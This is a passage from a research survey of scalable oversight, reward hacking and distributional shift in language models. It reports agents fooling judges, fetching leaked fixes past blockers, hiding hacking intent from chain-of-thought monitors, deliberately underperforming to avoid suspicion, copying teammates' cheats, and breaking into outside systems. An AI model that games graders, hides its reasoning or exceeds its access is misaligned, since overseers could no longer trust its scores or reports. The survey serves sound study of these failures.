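Early debate experiments often used reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helped when only the debaters could see the passage, but much less when the judge could read it too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the whole problem. A stronger model answered a coding or logic question, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, compared with letting the stronger model argue unopposed. In those three, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

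The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. This pattern is plausible but not established, since it rests on only five pairings. Cutting the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one critique gave most of the benefit with fewer steps. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that critics trained through RL gave more helpful feedback but did not get much better at telling right answers from wrong ones until the training was split into two stages.

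Those debates graded finished answers, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, used debate as the training signal. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers kept the correct answers out of the training and used them to see when the model was fooling the judge.

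Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy held steady for much longer and peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The steadiness matters more than the small gain of about two points, because on a task with no answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

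The critic also cheated. In early runs, it won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer, but that left an honest critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. They expect debate training to end in judge-hacking by default unless designers restrict the players.

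Human judges can also be misled by the beliefs they start with. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing one copy argue for a single answer did not help. But participants were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

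Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models started with high scores, which left less room for improvement. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that in debates about COVID-19, models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% of claims correctly, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Whether people or models make better judges probably depends on how much each already knows about the subject.

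### What labs have put to use

The clearest case of adoption is OpenAI's code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes training it as part of two of the company's coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. CriticGPT had influenced the methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can search a whole codebase and run the code, whereas most earlier attempts had access to little beyond the changed lines.

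Trębacz and colleagues preferred missing some bugs to annoying programmers, because people ignore a noisy reviewer. They wanted comments that maximise

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{human verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each $C$ is a cost. A comment about a typo in a private notebook may be correct and still not be worth reading. When training models to write code, OpenAI has the opposite priority. Its automated checks try to catch as many errors as possible, can afford false alarms, and can use extra information about the task. Trębacz and colleagues don't specify how many of those checks are critics in the CriticGPT sense.

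OpenAI's automated reviewer checks every proposed code change inside the company, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Programmers altered their code after 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer serves the original purpose of helping people judge work they no longer have time to read. However, it uses the same underlying model as the code writer, so the two may share blind spots. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often authors act on comments, which is 46% of the time for code that Codex wrote and 53% for code that people wrote.

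DeepSeek has made a trained verifier part of the reward. A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, and many proofs have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a model to list a proof's flaws and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. This verifier earned reward for matching experts' scores, but it could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore added a second model, a meta-verifier, to check that the flaws were real.

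The model that writes proofs also had to assess its own work. For a correctly formatted answer, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self-assessment}}$$

where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score and $R_{\text{self-assessment}}$ depends on how accurately the model judged its own proof. A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains what is wrong with it earns 0.24. If it claims the proof is perfect, it earns nothing.

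Mathematicians labelled the first proofs. Later, the verifier's own analyses helped them find flaws, which is very close to what recursive reward modelling proposed. In the last two rounds, the models did all the labelling, and their labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports using this data and reward method for Speciale, an experimental version of DeepSeek's general model. The main version relied on fixed rules and rubrics, much as V4 later did. This use of a trained verifier is therefore more than academic but not routine.

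These accounts from OpenAI and DeepSeek describe critics and verifiers, but not debate or amplification. Kenton and colleagues present their debate training as research, and Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment on Sonnet 4 was a one-off. On this evidence, all three methods are still confined to research, though a lab could be using one without saying so.

### Why uptake has been slow

One explanation is that labs found plenty of tasks that a program can check. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a standard training method and attributes essentially all of the model's gains to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks. Labs can also create such tasks. For V3.2, DeepSeek had an agent build 1,827 environments with problems hard to solve but easy to verify, such as planning a trip that never repeats a hotel and stays within a budget that depends on the room price. A short program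 can check the plan, so oversight methods such as debate are unnecessary for this kind of task.

Where work can be checked, the newer methods mostly don't beat simpler grading. Kenton and colleagues' debate model never caught up with the one trained on correct answers, and it took more training to reach its peak. *RLVP* (2026) compared a fixed rule with a critic that was the same model as the agent. The rule worked as a training reward in every run. The critic caught every violation but was useless as a reward because it also raised false alarms about 6% of the time.

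A shortage of tasks that labs could check with existing methods probably explains more of their move to scalable oversight. DeepSeek built its proof verifier when checking final answers was no longer enough, and OpenAI built its reviewer when models were writing more code than people could read.

Debate's problems don't explain why labs grade open-ended work with rubrics instead, since rubrics also have serious problems. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to exploit the graders on medical and science tasks. Stronger graders reduced this but didn't end it, and answers still became more complete but less accurate and less relevant. Debate might do better, but there is little evidence either way. Researchers mostly test it on questions with known answers so that they can measure whether it works, but labs need it least for those questions. Kenton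 and colleagues consider its performance on tasks without an answer key the most critical open question.

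## Reward hacking: how labs find it and patch it

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game in which players score points for hitting targets along the course. In December 2016, six months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an RL agent that had learned to play it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race.

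In their post, Amodei and Jack Clark suggested that the agent could learn from examples of human play, or that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. Language models now get both kinds of training and still reward hack.

### Three causes that still matter

Amodei and colleagues listed six causes of reward hacking, and three of them come up constantly with language models.

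One cause of reward hacking is that the reward is based on an incomplete view of whether the goal has been met. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could earn full reward with its camera off. Coding models have the same problem when they are rewarded for passing a few tests, because software can pass them without working.

Goodhart's law applies to measures that track the goal well until training optimizes heavily for them. For example, users usually give a thumbs-up to good answers, but they also give it to flattery, which does little harm until a model trained on those ratings learns to flatter much more.

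The third cause is a grader that the agent can tamper with, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called environmental embedding. This was a remote worry for an agent playing Atari games, but a coding agent works at a command line, and the tests that score it may be in the folder it is editing.

### When the score is people's approval

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), OpenAI researchers measured how far they could train a language model against a reward model before the answers got worse. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model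 scored those answers.

The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, even as the smaller model's score went on climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Best-of-$n$ means writing $n$ answers and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ measures how fast the reward model's mistakes reduce that gain. Under best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

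The KL penalty, which is meant to guard against this, had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve answers at any given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. Larger reward models did help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

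A lab training a real product has no gold model to show when further optimization starts to make the product worse, and may find out from its users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

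OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem because they relied on similar measures. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update. It began a full rollback on 28 April. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics are good.

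In the other well-known case, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and later models mentioned goblins even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage playful, nerdy language had scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

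Creature words also increased at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI found many of them in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which fits a loop in which a model's rewarded answers become training examples for later models. Amodei and colleagues had listed feedback loops as another cause of reward hacking, with the example of an advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular.

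OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to stop the model mentioning goblins. The mentions did little harm, but tracing even this obvious verbal tic took months. A reward that slightly favoured overconfidence, for example, would be harder to spot.

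### When the score is a test

Developers often build coding tasks for RL from bugs that programmers have already fixed. They copy a project, rewind it to the point before the fix, give the agent the bug report and score its work with hidden tests. Git, the project's version-control system, records every change. If the copy still contains the history from after that point, the agent can look up the real fix instead of working one out.

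*Maco-RL* (2026), which describes RL on a mixture of agent tasks, reports that agents in one early run used leaked solutions in 12.33% of their attempts at one set of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. An attempt that used a leak was therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't, so much of the training signal reinforced looking for leaks. The researchers removed the leaks they found and protected the test files from tampering.

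Alibaba's Qwen team ran into the same problem with a fairly small coding model. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual precautions of deleting the copy's branches, tags and links to the original project. Later in training, the agents got round these by reconnecting the copy to GitHub, which hosts the original code, or by downloading the project's history again. The team didn't want to cut off the internet, because agents need it to install software and read documentation.

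The team added a blocker that stops any command containing both a link to a code repository and a network term such as "git" or "curl", and tells the agent what it did wrong. When the researchers trained agents without the blocker, the agents learned to use various Git commands to fetch the answers as they became more capable. Agents trained with it learned to work for longer, and their average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130. After reading samples of the agents' work, the researchers reported that the blocker had effectively eliminated reward hacking. That may be true of the hacks they knew to look for, but an agent might get past the blocker by splitting the link and the network term between two commands.

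The simplest remedy proposed in 2016 was "careful engineering", which included isolating the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs, which they could do honestly or by shortcut. One agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries. It found an index file left over from the grader and copied the answers in two steps instead of the usual eight or so. Engineering fixes that restricted access to files, protected the grader and checked each step cut the rate of such exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no measurable loss of successful work.

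*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, keeps its own clean copy of the source code and the checking programs. One model edited a tool that collected its changes, to hide the ones it wasn't supposed to make, but no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score.

Labs have good reason to find and patch reward hacks, since a model that looks up fixes in training is no use on a bug that nobody has fixed. Learning to hack can also make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotage, though Anthropic has reduced that effect by telling models during training that the hack is allowed. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

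### What a monitor has to catch

When a lab can't close every loophole, it can try to catch the hacks and give them no reward. How good does the monitor have to be? Suppose honest work on some task passes 30% of the time and a hack passes 90% of the time. If the monitor catches a fraction $c$ of hacks and those score zero, the average reward for hacking is $0.9(1-c)$, and hacking pays as long as

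$$0.9(1-c) > 0.3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

If a monitor catches half of all hacks, hacking still earns an average reward of 0.45 per attempt, compared with 0.3 for honest work. RL will keep reinforcing the hack until the monitor catches more than two thirds of them.

The monitor needs to be better on harder tasks. If honest work passes only 10% of the time, the monitor has to catch almost 89% of hacks. GRPO, the RL algorithm that compares each attempt with others in its group, makes this worse. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If eight of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1, each of those eight gets a training weight of 1. If a hack is the only rewarded attempt of the 16, its weight is about 3.9. For this reason, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts that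 hard problems raise the chance that a model learns to exploit its grader.

The model has to come across a hack by chance before it can learn it. The same study examined 174,760 answers from a model before training and found only 19 that fitted any of 14 patterns of hacking. In control runs where the researchers had not planted any hacks, the model learned none within 300 training steps.

Penalizing the agent for caught hacks would lower the detection rate needed to deter hacking. In the first example, if a caught hack scored −0.5 instead of zero, the monitor would need to catch only about 43% of hacks. But the agent could avoid the penalty without giving up hacking, by hacking in ways the monitor misses. That would score up to 0.9 per attempt, compared with only 0.3 for not hacking.

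In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested a monitor that looked for reward hacking in the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. At first, the reasoning contained plenty of evidence. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces passages in which OpenAI's models decide to cheat, one of which ends "Let's hack." According to Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, when the monitor became part of the reward, agents under strong optimisation kept hacking but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models learned to conceal their hacks even though the penalties depended only on their final actions, and carried the concealment over to new tasks.

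The lesson for labs is to use the monitor to find hacks and then fix the environment, but to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward. Labs give up some immediate control over the model this way, but its reasoning stays informative. Even then, the reasoning can leave things out. In Thaman's tests, models that showed their reasoning gave no explicit rationale for 28% of their exploits.

Monitors of this kind are the closest thing to what the 2016 paper called adversarial reward functions. Amodei and colleagues imagined a reward function that was itself an agent and searched for cases that the system rated highly but a person would rate low. The critic in Google DeepMind's debate training did something similar. More often, a model audits the work afterwards. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of real coding problems. Rogero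 reports that the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution. Amodei and colleagues thought that the checker would have to be more powerful than the agent, which is a problem for a lab auditing its best model because it may have no stronger one to use.

### Loopholes left open on purpose

Amodei and colleagues also suggested trip wires, which are weaknesses that designers leave in on purpose to detect whether an agent exploits them. By 2026 these had become a research tool. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models text-based games and a mock file system. They hid either the game's solution or source code with an exploitable bug in the file system. A program records whether the model uses the loophole, so nobody has to judge whether it cheated.

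Planted loopholes also make it easy to test whether telling a model not to hack reduces hacking. Roth and colleagues found that instructions to follow the rules reduced hacking in all five models they tried, and explicit bans reduced it further but did not eliminate it. The evaluation group METR got worse results in one 2025 test, which Rogero reproduces. A model hacked in 80% of attempts, and adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference. When it was asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it hacked in 95% of attempts.

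A faulty test is another kind of trip wire, because correct code can't pass it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used one in its coding tasks and other traps elsewhere. One model played a customer-service agent who had to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers checked whether it left out the link more often with angry customers. Giving a model a way to report that it couldn't do a task, or warning it about a specific exploit, substantially reduced the gaming but didn't end it.

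"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warned that a capable agent might recognise trip wires and cheat elsewhere. Published benchmarks make this easier, because future models may train on descriptions of those benchmarks.

Several other remedies from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are now common and rarely thought of as safety measures. RLHF usually relies on reward pretraining, in which a fixed reward function is fitted before RL begins, and Gao and colleagues showed the limits of this approach. Pass-or-fail graders cap the reward automatically, but a cap doesn't help if a hack earns a pass. OpenAI combines rewards from many sources, as the 2016 paper suggested, and the GPT-4o update showed that adding one more can make the mixture worse. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tries to predict a model grader's weak points before training begins, which may be the closest match to the 2016 proposal to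 make learned rewards resist adversarial examples.

Three ideas have no documented counterpart in the training of current models. Model lookahead would penalise an agent for planning to tamper with its reward. Variable indifference would remove an agent's incentive to influence certain things, such as its reward function. Adversarial blinding would train a network so that it couldn't represent how its reward arises. Labs do hide grader files from agents, but a model that has had a lot of RL training can still guess that a grader exists and what it probably checks.

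### How often models hack

Published rates run from almost nothing to most attempts, largely because researchers count different things.

| Source | What counts as a hack | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *OWE-Bench* | Pursuing the score without doing the engineering work | 1.3% of 2,912 trials |
| Thaman | Taking a shortcut when an honest solution exists | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
| Roth and colleagues | Using a planted loophole at least once in three games | 8.5% to 28.5%, depending on the model |
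| Cursor, cited by Rogero | Retrieving a known fix, as a share of successes | 63% for Claude Opus 4.8 |
| METR, cited by Rogero | Attempting to hack an early version of the MirrorCode tasks | About 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 |

The 63% and the 1.3% are compatible because Cursor looked only at successful attempts, on a benchmark whose answers the model could find, while *OWE-Bench* counted every trial. According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in March 2026 that, in its own testing, Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and searched for the encrypted answers. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and 16 failures.

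Removing the answers doesn't stop a model from searching for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, with no network access and with all later commits removed from the copy. Nearly every model still searched for the answers. Typically, a model tried to solve the problem honestly, got stuck, and then searched the project's history, Git's raw storage, and finally the rest of the disk. Gui thinks models learned this in RL environments that leaked the answers.

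That is plausible, given what happened at Qwen, but Gui's tests can't confirm it because they start with finished models. The count may also slightly overstate the problem, since Gui's most serious category includes listing installed packages and system libraries, which an honest programmer might do to find out why something won't build. The same behaviour can be much worse when models are less securely contained. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

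Rogero collects three conflicting findings on whether stronger models hack more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark paper ImpossibleBench reports the same pattern, except for Claude models. SpecBench reports that more capable models hacked less overall. In Thaman's tests, which mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, the two most successful models were Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.5 never hacked on the standard tasks, while o3 did so 11.8% of the time.

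The kind of training seems to affect reward hacking more than a model's ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models in which the second had gone through RL for reasoning. In every pair, the second model gamed its task more often, by 32% to 170%, and the effect was far larger on coding tasks than on others. Some of the increase may come from greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to game it. Thaman found a bigger gap between two DeepSeek models with the same pre-training. The one that relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning had a gaming rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for the one trained with RL alone. Those models also differed in the rest of their post-training, so RL may not explain the whole gap.

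Task difficulty is the other consistent factor. When Thaman made the tasks harder to solve honestly but left the shortcuts unchanged, exploit rates rose in all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. This may explain some of the disagreement about stronger models. On a fixed set of tasks, a better model gets stuck less often, so cheating helps it less, but labs keep giving better models harder tasks. A low exploit rate on an older benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will cheat on current tasks.

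### Models that aim at the grader

Hardening an environment removes an opportunity to hack without changing the model's goals, which are difficult to observe. A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader will behave the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, and OpenAI found a way to measure reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses this. They then gave both copies a coding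 task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the later model's honesty depended much more on what it believed would earn a reward. Over the training run, the model also sided with the grader more often in 14 coding tests, where the choice was as trivial as which kind of quotation marks to use.

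OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and safety training might have weakened the tendency. But Højmark and colleagues point to similar signs in Anthropic's models. According to the company's system cards, early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check. A Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

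If a model mainly follows its grader, training it on more varied tasks may not help, because following the grader earns a high score on every new task. Good results on alignment tests are also less reassuring for such a model, since those tests have graders too.

Vaid's experiments at Harvard Business School show that a model's surroundings can matter as much as its training. About 20,000 agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, with instructions not to cheat to pass it. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

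Rejecting cheats did not fully stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that even a rejected cheat shows them how to cheat. The experiments support both explanations, since agents copied the same code much more often when it was labeled "accepted".

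The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking probably depends on the setting.

The effect faded when agents could no longer see the cheat. If the conversation went on to another problem, the cheating rate was 70% for agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. Warnings from honest teammates also helped. In one test, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after a second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are weak evidence of how often a real team of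 agents would start cheating. They suggest that a company running such a team should delete a rejected cheat from the shared record, because labeling it as rejected is not enough to stop other agents from copying it.

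## Distributional shift: performance on unfamiliar inputs

A system whose reward cannot be hacked can still fail if it has to work in conditions unlike those it was trained in. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed that such a system should perform well anyway or, failing that, detect that it is performing badly, so that it can ask a person for help or act cautiously. As a first project, the paper suggested a speech recogniser whose confidence stays accurate on noisy and accented recordings, even if its transcripts are poor.

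Labs have made more progress on getting models to perform well on unfamiliar inputs than on detecting when they perform badly. They have done so mostly without the statistical methods that take up much of the 2016 paper's discussion of the problem.

### Reweighting the data

Suppose a company tests a speech recogniser on recordings like its training data, of which 90% are clean and 10% noisy. The recogniser gets 5% of words wrong in clean speech and 30% in noisy speech, so the measured error rate is

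$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 7.5\%$$

But the company's customers talk in cars and kitchens, and half of their recordings are noisy. Their error rate is

$$0.5 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 17.5\%$$

The company can work this out without transcribing a single customer's recording. It needs to know only how common each kind of input $x$ is in use, $p^*(x)$, and in the training data, $p_0(x)$. Each test recording then counts in proportion to $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, a method called importance weighting. Clean recordings get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and noisy ones get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted error rate is

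$$0.9 \times \frac{0.5}{0.9} \times 5\% + 0.1 \times \frac{0.5}{0.1} \times 30\% = 17.5\%$$

The company can also use the weights in training, so that mistakes on noisy speech count for more.

Importance weighting becomes unreliable when the two distributions are far apart. If only 0.1% of the company's recordings were noisy, each noisy one would need a weight of 500. A test set of 10,000 recordings would contain about ten of them, and those ten would carry half the total weight. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the weighted test would be about as informative as 40 unweighted recordings. If the company had no noisy recordings, it couldn't calculate a weight for them, because doing so would require dividing by zero.

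The method also relies on an assumption called covariate shift, which is that the mix of inputs changes but the right output for each input does not:

$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$$

Some methods for handling distributional shift assume that the correct output for a given input stays the same in the new setting. This is reasonable for transcription, since the same sounds usually stand for the same words. It is false for a question like "Who is the prime minister?", because an election can change the answer. Amodei and colleagues worried that a system relying on this assumption could fail silently, because designers usually lack the correct answers from the new setting that they would need to test it. They pointed to methods that assume less, several of them from econometrics, and to ways of estimating a model's error rate from unlabelled data.

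Nobody could calculate the importance weights for a chatbot with any confidence, because its training data covers much of the internet and its future inputs could be anything people type. A lab with many users can avoid this problem by testing the model on a sample of their conversations.

### Robustness methods meet real data

Researchers had also developed many training methods meant to make image classifiers robust. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether these methods worked by running 204 classifiers through 213 test conditions. All the conditions were based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was then the field's standard test. Some were synthetic, such as digitally added blur or fog, while others used unaltered photographs and video frames from new sources.

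More accurate classifiers tend to do better on every test, so the researchers had to separate robustness from accuracy. They fitted a curve, $\beta$, that predicts an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the standard test. A classifier's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new images. If classifiers that score 80% on the standard test usually score 68% on the new images, then a classifier that scores 80% on the standard test and 71% on the new images has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

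Most of the special methods added no robustness on natural images, and robustness to synthetic changes did not reliably predict robustness to real ones. Training on adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier) made predictions steadier between neighbouring video frames than the curve predicted. But it also lowered overall accuracy, so on average these classifiers did worse on those frames than ordinary classifiers did. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several kinds of natural shift, and the leading examples gained just one or two points. A large quantity of data was not enough by itself, since one classifier trained on 300 million images came out slightly below the curve.

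*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found much the same outside ImageNet. It assembled ten datasets from practical uses such as wildlife monitoring and medicine. A tumour detector was 93.2% accurate on tissue slides from the hospitals it had trained on, but 70.3% accurate at a new hospital. Three specialised methods did worse than ordinary training at the new hospital, scoring 59.5% to 68.4%, although results varied a lot from run to run.

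The specialised methods clearly helped on only one dataset, for detecting toxic comments. The ordinary model was 92.2% accurate on average but only 56.0% accurate for the demographic group it handled worst. A method that gives more weight to the worst group raised the worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. Like importance weighting, this method could work because the training data already contained examples from that group.

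The benchmark can't show how common such failures are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy fell. They left out several on which the shift made no appreciable difference, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places.

### Training on almost everything

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also briefly described what it called an engineering approach of collecting training data so varied that a model that performs well on all of it will probably perform well on new inputs. One of the paper's authors had seen this work in speech recognition. This approach prevailed, in the form of pre-training on a large part of the internet.

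Training on broader data had practical advantages over the alternatives. Developers don't have to predict where people will use the model or label which hospital each image came from, and the same data makes the model better at nearly everything else. The WILDS results also supported this approach. Where Koh and colleagues could add data from the new setting to the training mix, the resulting models did well in both settings. This suggests that the earlier models did worse in the new setting because they lacked the right examples, not simply because it was harder.

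The first striking success came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match 400 million images with their accompanying text. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP could classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels, and it shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted images by up to 75%. Most of this extra robustness disappeared when the researchers fitted a classifier to ImageNet using CLIP's features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the shifted images fell slightly.

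The CLIP researchers didn't think they had solved the underlying problem. CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic, very easy test, and a simple classifier working from raw pixels did better. Almost nothing in CLIP's training data looked like those digits. The researchers described their approach as a way around the problem that relied on the "naive assumption" that a large enough dataset would leave nothing unfamiliar.

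Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tested how much of CLIP's robustness came from similar images in its training data. They built a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions", such as sketches and paintings, in a collection of about 200 million web images. Then they trained one CLIP model on 57 million photographs and another on a random sample of the same size, which included renditions.

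| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. Training on photographs still helped, since models that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. The loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist at larger scales. Their extrapolation is reasonable given how steady the result was across that range.

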